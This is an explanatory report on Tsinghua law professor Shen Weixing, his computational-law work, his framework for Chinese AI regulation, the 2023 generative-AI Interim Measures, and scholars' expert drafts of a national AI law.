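# Shen Weixing on AI legislation and data rights in China

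## Shen Weixing's career and how China makes digital law

Shen Weixing (申卫星) is a professor of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing and director of its Institute for Studies on AI and Law. He trained as a civil lawyer, working on property, contracts and other relations between private parties, and was dean of Tsinghua's law school from 2016 to 2022. In those years he helped found a field that Tsinghua calls computational law, which joins law with computing. He has since written on how China should regulate AI and on who should hold property rights in data.

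Much about AI and data rights is still undecided in Chinese law. As of early December 2026, China had no comprehensive national AI law, and its Civil Code leaves the protection of data to other laws. Scholars address these gaps in journal articles and in expert drafts, which are unofficial bills written to influence legislators.

### From property law to the deanship

Shen took bachelor's and master's degrees in law at Jilin University, in north-eastern China, and taught there from 1992 to 2001. He holds a doctorate from the China University of Political Science and Law. After a postdoctoral fellowship at Peking University, he joined Tsinghua as an associate professor in June 2003 and became a full professor in December 2008. These dates come from his official CV, Tsinghua Law School's *SHEN Weixing* (2020), which also lists stays abroad in Cologne (1999–2000) and Freiburg (2002), at Harvard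 Law School as a Fulbright scholar (January to October 2009), and on a fellowship from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation (2015–2016). *Prof. Weixing Shen*, a short profile from IPIE, an international panel of researchers on the information environment, gives Freiburg as the location of the Humboldt stay.

Chinese civil law borrows many of its concepts from Germany, and Shen specialised early in one of them, the right of expectation (*Anwartschaftsrecht*). For example, if a seller keeps ownership of goods until the buyer pays the last instalment, the law protects the buyer's prospect of owning them in the meantime. Shen published a book on such rights in 2006. He also wrote on servitudes (limited rights over another person's land), on the right to live in a home that someone else owns, and on creditors' rights of priority. Much of this work is about dividing ownership into smaller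 rights and giving them to different people. He later used the same technique for data usufruct, his proposed right to use and profit from data separately from owning it.

Shen turned to AI late in his career. His CV lists 61 articles from 1991 to 2016, and judging by their titles, none is about data or AI. The recurring subjects are property, contract and health law, including organ donation and compulsory psychiatric treatment.

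Shen was dean of Tsinghua Law School from about July 2016 to July 2022, though several profiles still call him dean. He was vice dean in May 2016, when the Capital University of Economics and Business (CUEB) in Beijing introduced him by that title at a lecture he gave there. His predecessor, the constitutional lawyer Wang Zhenmin, served from 2008 to 2016 according to Huanqiu's *王振民*, a profile on a Chinese news site, and Tsinghua University dates the end of that term to July 2016. Tsinghua University's *SHEN Weixing* gives Shen's term as 2016–2022 and calls him "former Dean". The criminal lawyer Zhou Guangquan was dean from July 2022 to June 2025, according to Tsinghua Law School's *ZHOU Guangquan* (2020). As of June 2026, the school's *Current Administrators* listed the dean as Cui Guobin, who has also written on property rights in data.

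The profiles that list Shen as dean are old. Stanford Law School's *Weixing Shen* dates from 2019, when he still held the post. OxCAIGG's *Professor Weixing Shen*, from an Oxford commission on AI and governance, and Principles for Data Economy's *Weixing Shen*, from a joint project of American and European law institutes, also date from his deanship. Digital Law Journal's *Weixing Shen* lists him only as "Professor", the title he uses in his own recent work, such as Shen (2025), *论数据来源者与数据处理者的权利义务关系*, an article on the rights and duties of those who give rise to data and those who process it. Shen seems to have remained director of the AI and law institute after his deanship ended. The Tsinghua page that lists him as former dean also lists him as the institute's director, and it links to a news item from August 2025.

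According to his CV, Shen is also vice president of three national learned societies, for health law, legal education, and cyber and information law, and of Beijing's property law association. He sits on the executive council of the national civil law association.

### Computational law at Tsinghua

On 12 December 2018 Tsinghua's council approved the Institute for Studies on AI and Law, which the law school runs with the department of computer science, the School of Software and the School of Social Sciences. The institute was launched three days later at a conference that the law school billed as mainland China's first computational law forum (Tsinghua Law School, 2018). The new field interested both senior officials and technology companies. The keynote speakers included a deputy chairman of a committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, a deputy head of the national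 prosecution service, and Zhang Shuyuan, a vice president of the Supreme People's Court. Zhang hoped that Tsinghua would serve as a think tank and help to build "smart courts". Staff from Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, Microsoft and IBM also took part.

A second forum in September 2019 drew more than 200 participants. Six law schools formed an alliance there to develop the field (Tsinghua Law School, 2019): Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Southeast, Sichuan, Huazhong University of Science and Technology, and the AI and law school of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Shen gave a keynote on the field's prospects in China. He and his Tsinghua colleague Liu Yun also wrote the field's programmatic article, *法学研究新范式*, which covers the legal problems computing raises, the use of computation to study law, and the building of legal technology.

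Other universities spoke of internet law, data law or AI law, but Shen preferred "computational law". He explained why in Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), *“新时代复合型法治人才的培养”大家谈（笔谈）*, a set of nine short essays on legal education. He argued that a field named after a technology needs a new name with every invention, and that each new name leaves out the older technologies, whereas computation is a method that covers them all. The name also had some official support. In November 2020 the head of higher education at the Ministry of Education had listed computational law among the new subjects that combine arts and sciences, and the China Computer Federation had announced a branch for it.

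In the same collection, Long Weiqiu, then dean of law at Beihang University, was more sceptical of such ventures, having spent two decades on a similar effort. He grouped Tsinghua with his own school among those that build joint centres with engineers, and he thought such partnerships were hard to sustain. He wrote that engineering schools often fail to see the point of them, and that the law school may turn out to be the only enthusiastic partner. Long gave no evidence about Tsinghua in particular, but an institute's list of founding departments does not show that they all share the law school's enthusiasm.

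Tsinghua also has a master's programme (LL.M.) in computational law. OxCAIGG names Shen as the programme's coordinator, but neither OxCAIGG nor the law school's reports on the two forums give a starting date or curriculum. The 2022 essays show why a master's degree suits the purpose. Qu Maohui of Hunan University calculated that general courses take up about a third of the credits in a Chinese law degree and practical training at least a quarter. Once the compulsory law courses are added, there is little room for computing. One of Qu's suggestions was four years of computer science followed by a two-year master's in law.

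The best-documented research from these years is a project on software to assist judges, which Shen leads and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds through its key research programme. Its grant number, 2018YFC0831900, suggests that it dates from 2018. The English profiles describe its subject unclearly as "concerned civil and commercial cases", but the Chinese title refers to intelligent assistance in trying high-profile cases and cases that affect people's livelihoods. None of the profiles reports what software the project produced or whether any court adopted it. Du Qian, president of the Hangzhou Internet Court, told the 2019 forum that intelligent courts were still at a primary stage, and that the output of judicial AI was poor because it was difficult to extract consistent standards from past judgments. Language models have improved enormously since then, so Du's remarks describe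 the technology near the start of the project rather than what it can do now.

Shen holds a second state grant, from the National Social Science Fund, for research on the legal governance of the internet economy.

### Statutes, regulations, rules and policy

Chinese writing on digital law moves freely between documents of very different force, and Shen's is no exception. The main kinds are these:

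| Document | Who makes it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; ranks below only the constitution | Civil Code |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, the central government | Binding, but may not contradict a statute | Network Data Security Management Regulations |
| Departmental rules | Ministries and agencies | Binding within the agency's powers, below statutes and regulations | Interim Measures on generative AI |
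| Party policy document | Communist Party's Central Committee, often jointly with the State Council | Not law, but it directs those who make law | Twenty Data Measures |
| Expert draft | Scholars | None | Scholars' drafts of an AI law |

Three statutes come up repeatedly. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, combines the law of property, contract, personality rights, family, inheritance and civil wrongs in one text. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires the state to grade data by importance and requires those who handle data to protect it. The Personal Information Protection Law, also of 2021, sets the conditions under which companies and state bodies may handle information about identifiable people.

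In practice, a regulation can supply details that a statute leaves open. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people have their information moved from one company to another, on conditions that it leaves to the cyberspace regulator. Article 25 of the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, sets conditions that are not in the statute. As Shen notes, it limits the right to information that the person agreed to provide or that the company collected under a contract.

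The top rank of Chinese law contains almost nothing on property rights in data. Article 127 of the Civil Code is a single sentence providing that where other laws protect data and virtual property, those laws apply. At the 2019 forum, Zhang Xinbao of Renmin University complained that the provision, then part of an earlier statute, did not settle whether data are an object of property rights, and he called for separate legislation. The legislature copied the provision into the Code unchanged in 2020. Shen commented in his contribution to Wang and colleagues that the absence of any such law was exactly what legislators needed to fix.

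In December 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the Twenty Data Measures, a policy document on China's basic data system that refers to rights to hold, process and trade data. Nobody can sue on a policy document, but Shen cites a Shanghai appeal case registered in 2023 in which the court found that a company had a "right to hold data resources" in its factory prices, a phrase taken from the Measures. In March 2025 the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy, published a glossary that defines data property rights as proprietary rights over specific data. By then, terms that no statute contained had appeared in a judgment and an official glossary, which helps to explain why Shen treats the wording of the Measures almost as if it were legislation. The weakness of this approach is that the Party can change its wording without a vote in the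 legislature.

### How professors take part

A Chinese bill normally goes through three readings in the Standing Committee, which publishes drafts for public comment. Scholars study the changes between readings. Shen points out that the first draft of the Personal Information Protection Law, in October 2020, listed the orderly and free flow of personal information among its aims, and that the second draft, in April 2021, left this out. He takes the deletion as proof that legislators wanted to keep personal information, which belongs to the person, apart from data as an economic asset. That may be right, but the final text still lists the reasonable use of personal information among its aims, so the deletion alone is weak evidence.

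Professors can also take part in law-making more directly. Some hold official seats. Zhou Guangquan, Shen's successor as dean, is a vice-chair of the Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews bills for the National People's Congress before a vote, and by March 2023 had spent 15 years in national law-making, according to Tsinghua Law School. Others work on commission. For technical bills, the Legislation Law, which governs how China makes laws, allows the responsible body to bring in experts or ask a university to write a draft. A commissioned draft is only a proposal, and the ministry or committee that ordered it may rewrite or shelve it. Scholars can also write unsolicited drafts.

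Shen's lecture at CUEB in May 2016 is an example of the last kind of work. He went article by article through a draft of the Civil Code's opening part that civil law scholars had recently written. He wanted brain death to be the legal standard of death, partly because of its effects on organ donation and inheritance. He also wanted to drop the concept of a "civil act", which the 1986 law had used as a wider category alongside lawful transactions. The statute that the legislature passed in March 2017 dropped the concept but did not adopt brain death. Many other civil lawyers were commenting at the time, so the match on "civil act" is weak evidence that Shen's proposal led to the change.

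The older proposals in Shen's CV had equally mixed results. In a 2005 article, he argued for a right of residence, which lets a person live in a home that belongs to someone else. The legislature left it out of the 2007 Property Law but added it to the Civil Code in 2020. Shen had also argued since 1997 for a general system of priority rights among creditors, but the Code has none. In 2011 he published an article on the aims, principles and content of a draft housing security law, but China did not pass one over the next ten years.

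## Shen's framework for responsible AI and the 2023 rules on generative AI

In October 2022, a few months after his deanship ended, Shen published *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI*, an English-language chapter in a Cambridge handbook, with Liu Yun, his co-author on computational law. Shen and Liu (2022) describe a move in Chinese AI regulation from soft law, meaning non-binding norms such as ethical principles and voluntary standards, to hard law, meaning binding rules made by the state. They sort the binding rules by whether they regulate data, algorithms, platforms or a particular application.

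The chapter covers the law as it stood in 2021, before ChatGPT. In July 2023 China issued its first rules specifically for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These rules are a useful test of the framework because they deal with a technology the chapter hardly discusses.

### Why move from soft law to hard law

Shen and Liu count government opinions, technical standards and industry initiatives as soft law. Their main example is eight principles for AI, which a committee convened by the Ministry of Science and Technology published in June 2019. The principles include fairness, respect for privacy, controllability and "agile governance", which means finding and dealing with risks as they arise. No agency can punish a company for ignoring the principles, but companies can write them into contracts, and public opinion can press companies to follow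 them. A technical standard can also become binding if a law refers to it.

Shen and Liu think soft law suits a young technology because it can change quickly. A statute takes a long time to pass and commits everyone to one model of governance, so legislators worry that it will soon be out of date. Without new law, though, some of the problems a technology brings have no clear answer. In the meantime, Shen and Liu propose using China's existing statutes. They point out that codified law can often extend to new technologies, and most of the chapter shows how this works for AI. They treat a comprehensive AI law as a later step.

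The chapter's subtitle, "From Soft Law to Hard Law", overstates how complete the change was. Several of the hard rules were still drafts in 2021, and others were agency guidelines rather than statutes.

### Computational law and the four objects

When Shen and Liu introduce data, algorithms, platforms and application scenarios, they cite their own 2020 article on computational law, *法学研究新范式*. That footnote is the clearest link between the two texts, since the article's abstract does not list these four objects. In the abstract, they start by claiming that information technology is essentially computation, which has grown beyond arithmetic to include logical reasoning and even a way of observing the world. They trace the field's legal and technical problems to differences in the objects, methods and power of computation.

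Like Shen's choice of name for the field, the article was partly meant to end the fragmentation of "law plus information technology". The four objects serve that aim because a lawyer can ask the same four questions about products as different as a recommendation system and a self-driving car.

The article also predicted that the governance of computing would shift from rules set by authority towards governance by many parties. This is hard to reconcile with the chapter, where the main trend two years later is towards binding state rules. Shen and Liu could reply that the government gives equal weight to soft and hard law, as they say at the start of the chapter. But in that case, "from soft law to hard law" describes what is happening poorly.

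In his 2022 essay in the collection by Wang and colleagues, Shen extended the idea of law as computation. He wrote that judges apply legal codes by deduction, which fits symbolic AI's use of explicit rules, while case law relies on induction, which fits connectionist AI's learning from examples. Language models are connectionist but now work with both codes and precedents, so this contrast is much weaker.

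Chinese scholars still disagree about what computational law covers. *论计算法学的全球发展趋势* (2024), a statistical study of about twenty years of literature, found no consensus on the field's scope and warned that research in China might split into separate camps. In *数量关系法律现象实证研究之定位*, Qu Maohui and Zheng Jianfeng (2025) object that "computational law" is too imprecise a name for research that measures legal phenomena, and prefer "quantitative jurisprudence". Their objection concerns computational law as a research method, not the four objects of regulation.

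### The duties under each object

The chapter draws its rules from many statutes and lesser documents. These are the main ones:

| Object | Duty | Legal source |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Let people see, copy, transfer, correct and delete their information | Personal Information Protection Law, Arts. 45–47 |
| Data | Have a legal basis for handling personal information, such as consent, and explain the handling clearly | Same law, Arts. 13, 14 and 17 |
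| Data | Assess the impact in advance, keep records and audit compliance regularly | Same law, Arts. 54–56 |
| Data | Respond to a security failure at once and notify the authorities and the people affected | Same law, Art. 57; Data Security Law, Arts. 29–30 |
| Algorithms | Explain automated decisions that significantly affect a person, who may refuse a decision made by automation alone | Personal Information Protection Law, Arts. 24 and 48 |
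| Algorithms | Register high-risk recommendation services within ten working days | 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms, Art. 20 |
| Platforms | Set service agreements and trading rules openly, fairly and impartially | E-Commerce Law, Art. 32 |
| Platforms | Do not use algorithms to collude or to abuse a dominant position | Anti-Monopoly Law and the guidelines on platforms |
| Scenarios | Give residents another way into their building if they refuse facial recognition | Supreme People's Court provisions of 2021, Art. 10 |
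| Scenarios | Do not forge a person's face or voice | Civil Code, Arts. 1019 and 1023 |

The framework's most detailed rules concern data. An AI developer that handles personal information counts as a processor, so the ordinary duties of processors apply to training a model as well as running it. Breaching these duties can lead to compensation, administrative penalties or criminal charges. However, most of the duties depend on personal information. A system that controls machinery may use very little, in which case much of this part of the framework does not apply.

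Shen and Liu name four principles for algorithms: transparency, fairness, controllability and accountability. The 2021 draft on recommendation algorithms turned several of these into specific requirements. It required services to tell users that an algorithm was choosing what they saw, and to publish the algorithm's purpose and basic workings. It also banned discriminatory labels in user profiles and required a channel for complaints. For accountability, Shen and Liu also rely on the Civil Code and on the Product Quality Law, which makes producers strictly liable for unreasonable risks.

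To illustrate how developers build an AI system, Shen and Liu describe an "intelligent trial system" that their research group developed in the state-funded project on software for judges. They explain that developers usually start from pre-trained models, combine them and adjust some parameters. They report no results for the system.

Online platforms have their own heading because the authors saw them as the world's main AI innovators. Some scenario rules only apply a general statute to one industry, while others, such as those for food delivery, add new duties. In September 2020 a widely read report described how algorithms kept shortening delivery times and gave couriers routes that broke traffic rules. In July 2021 the market regulator and other agencies told platforms not to judge couriers by the "strictest algorithm", to allow flexible delivery times, and to consult couriers and unions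 before changing the rules.

### An example: higher prices for loyal customers

An online shop might charge regular customers more than new ones because its software predicts that the regular customers will not compare prices. Shen and Liu discuss this practice at several points in the chapter, and all four objects are relevant to it.

The shop needs data on past purchases, so it must have a legal basis for using that data and must tell customers what it does with it. Because it makes automated decisions about people, it must also assess the impact beforehand and keep a record.

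The algorithm must then treat customers fairly. The Personal Information Protection Law forbids automated decisions that set unreasonably different prices. The chapter cites Article 21 for this, but that seems to be a slip for Article 24, which covers automated decisions. The chapter also cites Article 18 of the E-Commerce Law as a ban on using personal information for price discrimination. As quoted in the chapter, that article requires shops to offer search results that do not depend on the customer's personal traits, but it does not directly address prices. The Personal Information Protection Law is therefore the stronger basis for a complaint.

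The platform rules depend on who sets the price. A marketplace with a dominant position can illegally abuse it by charging people according to their ability to pay or their habits, but a small shop has no such position. Finally, the scenario matters if the shop sells holidays, because rules from 2020 forbid online travel companies from setting unfair terms based on tourists' purchase records and preferences.

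The shop still doesn't know whether a discount for first-time buyers is legal, because that depends on what "unreasonable" means. The authors report that e-commerce companies disagree about whether such pricing is biased at all, though public opinion is mostly against it. The framework is useful for finding the relevant rules but gives little help in deciding a borderline case.

### Five types of risk

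Shen and Liu take their list of AI risks from a draft guideline on ethics, which China's national committee for information security standards issued in November 2020. It has five types:

- Loss of control: a system goes beyond what its developers and deployers planned, understood or can control.
- Social risk: abuse or misuse of AI damages social values or causes other systemic harm.
- Infringement: AI harms people's basic rights, bodies, privacy or property.
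- Discrimination: AI treats particular groups unfairly.
- Liability: it is unclear who is responsible for what.

The framework has many rules on infringement, discrimination and liability, but it addresses loss of control only in a short passage under the heading of algorithms and a few rules on cars and finance under scenarios. Its first measure against loss of control is a proposal in a draft regulation from the city of Shenzhen for social experiments on how AI affects behaviour, jobs, incomes and equality. Such experiments could reveal harm, but they would not stop a system that was already out of control.

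The rules for self-driving cars and automated investment advice are more useful. Cars must pass tests on closed roads before going on open roads, where they need a driver ready to take over. Under guidance that the central bank and other agencies issued in 2018, financial firms must avoid using algorithms similar to one another's, because this could make markets less stable. If a faulty system disturbs the market, the firm must step in and adjust the system or shut it down.

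Both sets of rules are written for a system that does one job, watched by a person who can take over in time. The framework's biggest gap now is that the chapter has no comparable rules for general-purpose AI, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous behaviour before release. The omission is understandable in a text about the law of 2021.

### What became of the drafts

The most important draft in the chapter dealt with recommendation algorithms. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published it in August 2021, and the final version has been in force since March 2022. The draft already covered algorithms that generate or synthesise content as well as those that rank or recommend it, and the Interim Measures now apply the final version's filing system to generative AI.

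Other drafts took longer. Shenzhen's AI regulation took effect in November 2022, and national rules on unfair competition online followed in September 2024. The chapter also mentions rules on commercial facial recognition that the Cyberspace Administration had drafted in December 2020 but not released. National rules on facial recognition took effect in June 2025, though it is unclear how much they draw on that draft.

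### What the Interim Measures require

The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures on 10 July 2023, and they came into force on 15 August. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other bodies take technical measures against it.

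Companies, universities and other organisations are exempt from the 2023 rules if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that this greatly eased the burden on research and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI internally. The exemption helps developers less if they plan a public product, because Article 7 regulates the data that providers use for training and Article 19 lets inspectors ask where the data came from. A company that ignores these rules during research may be unable to comply at launch.

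Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. If people label the training data, the provider must give them clear rules, train them and check samples of their work.

A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment, and its provider must file the algorithm with the regulator. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023) call these the core requirements in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. They also report that a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect. The store cited earlier rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated or AI-altered media.

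Once a service is running, the provider has the same legal responsibilities as a producer of online content. Generated content must follow "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to subvert the state, promote terrorism or spread harmful false information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the problem by retraining the model or similar means, and report it. The provider must also label generated images and videos, protect what users type in, handle complaints, and keep minors from becoming too dependent on the service.

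### How the rules softened between April and July 2023

The Cyberspace Administration had published a stricter draft on 11 April 2023. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, Kawashima Fujio (川島, 2025) calls the draft extremely control-oriented and the July text a sudden turn towards innovation. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, Jia and Wang (2023) likewise found the final version much more supportive than expected.

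The exemption for research and internal use was one of the main changes from the April draft, which covered both the development and the use of generative AI products for the public. The final text also added articles that encourage innovation, shared computing power and public training data.

Cai Peng (2023) compared the draft and final versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* and judged that the duties had become more restrained. For example, the draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse. The final text requires them to take effective measures to improve these qualities, a standard that a company training on billions of web pages might be able to meet. The draft also gave providers three months to stop a model from producing the same banned content again, but the final text sets no deadline.

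Penalties became lighter too. PwC China (2023) noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* that the final version dropped the draft's fines and regulators' power to end a service permanently. The draft capped fines at 100,000 yuan, so removing the power to close a service was probably the bigger concession. Regulators can still suspend a service and impose fines where another statute, such as the Personal Information Protection Law, provides for them. The bans on political content remained.

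### How well the framework fits the Interim Measures

Searches in Chinese found no comment by Shen on the Interim Measures, though he may have made one. The comparison here applies his framework to them and should not be read as his own view.

Much of the Interim Measures fits the four objects. They have rules on training data, algorithm filing and complaints, and they let special rules for news, film and literature take priority. Article 4 names algorithms, data and platforms together, in a ban on using advantages in them to create monopolies or compete unfairly. This fit does not show that Shen influenced the drafters, since the Measures rest largely on the same statutes as the chapter and some similarity was likely in any case.

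The framework fits the 2023 rules least well on generated content and on the model itself. Many of the provider's heaviest duties concern the model's output, which is neither data about a person nor a decision about one. The chapter covers forged faces and voices, and the algorithm rules it discusses restrict illegal information, but content is not one of its four objects. General-purpose models are also difficult to fit because one model can serve many scenarios. Qin Ruibiao (2024) sees this problem in the Measures themselves. *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* argues that their reliance on risk grading, platform responsibility and transparent algorithms comes from an earlier era of AI and does not yet suit an industry in which many applications run on one large model. If Qin is right, the criticism also applies to Shen and Liu's framework, since platforms and transparent algorithms are central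 to it.

Neither text does much to address loss of control. The government's Q&A on the Measures lists false information, harm to personal information rights, data security, and bias as the problems that generative AI has caused. By contrast, *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, an article in a Beijing Institute of Technology journal, includes loss of control among generative AI's legal risks and attributes it to abilities that emerge unexpectedly in large models. The Measures require providers to correct a model that produces illegal content, but they have no specific rule for a model that acts in ways its developer cannot control.

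## Whether China should pass an AI law, and what the expert drafts propose

The Interim Measures cover only generative AI and rank below statutes. A comprehensive AI law would put the rules for all kinds of AI into one national statute. Since 2023, several groups of Chinese scholars have published expert drafts of such a law. Shen's documented work on AI legislation predates these drafts and consists of research and advice.

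### Shen's documented role

Almost everything known about this work comes from one sentence in the 2022 chapter. In it, Shen and Liu Yun write that "the author of this paper" advised on AI legislation at a consultation in December 2020 and in 2021 took on a project for the Ministry of Science and Technology called "Research on Major Legislative Issues of AI". The same person also joined a study of facial recognition rules for the Legislative Affairs Commission, which prepares bills for the legislature's Standing Committee. Shen and Liu don't say which of them this was. It was more likely Shen, who is the former dean and is named first, but Liu could have done some or all of this work.

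The consultation took place on 23 December 2020 at the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, China's top political advisory body. Eleven advisers spoke and nearly 60 others commented online, according to Xinhua's *China's political advisors discuss AI ethical rules, laws* (2020). They asked for laws in areas such as face recognition, speech synthesis and autonomous driving, and for more research on property rights in data. Xinhua does not name the speakers, so we cannot tell from its account which author took part. A single AI law is not among the suggestions it lists.

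Deputies to China's legislature proposed a law on AI development in 2018, one on managing AI applications in 2019 and one on AI governance in 2021. Shen and Liu report that the authorities mostly referred such proposals for research. In its plan for 2020, the legislature's Standing Committee called for attention to the legal issues of AI, blockchain and gene editing, but did not schedule a bill.

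Shen is also reported to have led an expert draft of an AI law, but no source confirms this. Searches found no draft under his name and no dated public statement by him on an AI law apart from the chapter. The searches were not exhaustive, and a draft written for a ministry might never have become public. The report may have grown out of the 2021 ministry project, but that is a guess. Without a text, nobody can say what risk tiers or safety duties such a draft would contain.

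### The Model Law

The best-known draft comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. Zhou Hui, deputy director of its office for cyber and information law, led the team, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a set of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The team published version 1.0 of its Model Law in August 2023, and version 2.0 was in circulation by 2024. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, is the latest version, published in June 2025. It lists 30 creators, who include neither Shen nor Liu Yun.

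The main tool in version 1.0 is a negative list. Products and services on the list need a permit, while those off it only need to be filed with the authorities. A new National AI Office would be in charge of AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the full text, and these are its main safety duties:

| Who | Duty | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| All developers and providers | Test security before release, monitor risks and fix defects at once | 33, 34 |
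| Providers off the negative list | File details of the service, including a safety self-assessment, within ten working days of launch | 44 |
| Developers and providers on the list | Get a permit, carry out safety assessments, and keep technical documents and a quality management system | 24, 42, 50 |
| Providers on the list | Ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time while a system runs automatically | 50 |
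| Developers of foundation models | Manage security risks, set fair rules of use, and set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders | 43 |

A company needs the permit before it starts research and development on a listed product, not just before release. It must be a legal entity established in China, have a Chinese citizen in charge, and employ specialist staff for safety and human supervision. The regulator checks the application within 10 working days and normally decides within 45 days, which it can extend by 10 more. The company must apply again if changes to the technology, its uses or its users alter the risk. A developer that updates its model every few weeks could therefore have to apply often.

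How strict the law would be depends mostly on which systems the regulator puts on the list, as Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation behind the translation, pointed out in DigiChina's forum. The draft gives the regulator only two criteria: how important a system is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, stole or misused it. The harm criterion is about security against outsiders, so it would cover a model that is dangerous if stolen or misused, but it does not mention harm caused by a system's own behaviour. The regulator could still list a system that poses that risk because of its importance.

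Zhou saw the rules on foundation models and human control as a response to the risks of increasingly advanced AI. They address loss of control more fully than the Interim Measures do. However, Article 43 closely resembles Article 58 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires large online platforms to set up an outside supervisory body and publish social responsibility reports. The draft therefore treats foundation model developers much like large platforms. It does not specifically require tests for dangerous abilities, and the duty to let people take over applies only to providers on the negative list.

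Fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue. Read literally, though, the general penalty clause does not cover the duty to test before release, because it applies to breaches of Articles 34 to 51 and the testing duty is in Article 33. This is probably a numbering mistake, since Article 51 lists the regulator's own tasks. The penalty for working without a permit similarly refers to Article 32, which lets the public ask the regulator questions, instead of Article 24.

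In 2022, Shen and Liu named three key elements of a comprehensive AI law: a record of the types of AI risk, a mechanism for identifying risks and a mechanism for resolving them. The Model Law has detailed rules on the last two. Providers must assess risks before and during use and keep the records for at least three years. If a security incident is traced to the development stage, the developer must warn other providers and suspend or withdraw the product until it has solved the problem. The draft largely lacks a record of risk types because it leaves the choice of risky products to the future list.

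Version 3.0 keeps the negative list but adds help for business. Its official summary describes a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, tax incentives for small and medium-sized companies, and support for open-source development. The draft also adds protection for whistleblowers and rights for users. A new mechanism would check whether existing and proposed rules still suit the technology, one answer to the worry that an AI law would soon be out of date.

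Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, analyse the Model Law alongside China's existing rules. All five appear to have helped create version 3.0 of the Model Law, so theirs is not an outside assessment.

### The Scholars' Draft and the Zhejiang draft

A second group published its Scholars' Draft on 16 March 2024. The first two people listed in the drafting group are Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. No source confirms that Shen or Liu Yun took part.

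Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for the misuse of AI. It also allows developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases and protects intellectual property in works that people create with AI. On safety, the draft singles out "critical AI" for special attention in its rules on compliance and supervision, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals. The Model Law also singles out one class of systems for closer attention.

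The Scholars' Draft also encourages insurance against AI risks. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University told Global Times that policy incentives would bring insurers into the market, and that better digital literacy would help control risks from the user's side. Insurance can pay for damage and give companies a financial reason to be careful, but unlike a permit, it does not let the regulator stop a dangerous project before it begins.

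Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published version 1.0 of the newest draft in October 2026. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) names these institutions but no individual leader, and does not connect the draft with Shen. The draft addresses questions such as whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, who is responsible when a language model gives a wrong answer, and how victims of deepfake videos can collect evidence and enforce their rights.

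Scholars told Caixin that the Zhejiang draft protects users and responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on smaller firms. The complaint about procedures would apply especially to the Model Law, since a company with a listed product needs a permit before it can start research.

The leaders of the first two drafts debated the law in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a collection of essays in a Beihang University journal. This was one of the main public exchanges about the law. None of the eight contributors was from Tsinghua, so Shen and his colleagues took no part, though that does not rule out a Tsinghua draft.

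### Whether to legislate now or wait

That collection's editors wrote in 2024 that most scholars wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Some prominent scholars have continued to call for a law. Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for progress in December 2025, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

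Li Shuguang, dean of law at Tianjin University, called for faster work on an "AI Basic Law" at a conference in September 2026. According to ScienceNet's *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* (2026), Li argued that AI now acts in the real world and increasingly takes part in markets. He wanted rules for identifying AI agents, authorising them, and recording and controlling their actions. Agents are difficult to regulate one industry at a time because the same agent can shop, manage investments and negotiate contracts, which is a good reason to have at least some common rules.

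On the other side, Zhi Zhenfeng argues for rules in particular fields first and a unified law later. He works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, like the Model Law team, so the academy does not have a single position. In an interview for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), he said that small, targeted laws have already dealt with practical problems, and that AI is so varied that a law covering all of it might contain only vague principles. He added that court cases and local experiments can provide experience for the national law.

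Zhi thinks the right time for a comprehensive law depends on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industry uses it, and the existing system of rules. The first condition is hard to apply because AI is changing so quickly that legislators could always say they do not understand it well enough yet. Zhi does not explain how they would know when to stop waiting. His plans for the next three to five years also show the limits of the current approach, since he wants to move requirements such as algorithm filing and safety assessments from departmental rules into higher-ranking law to give them more authority.

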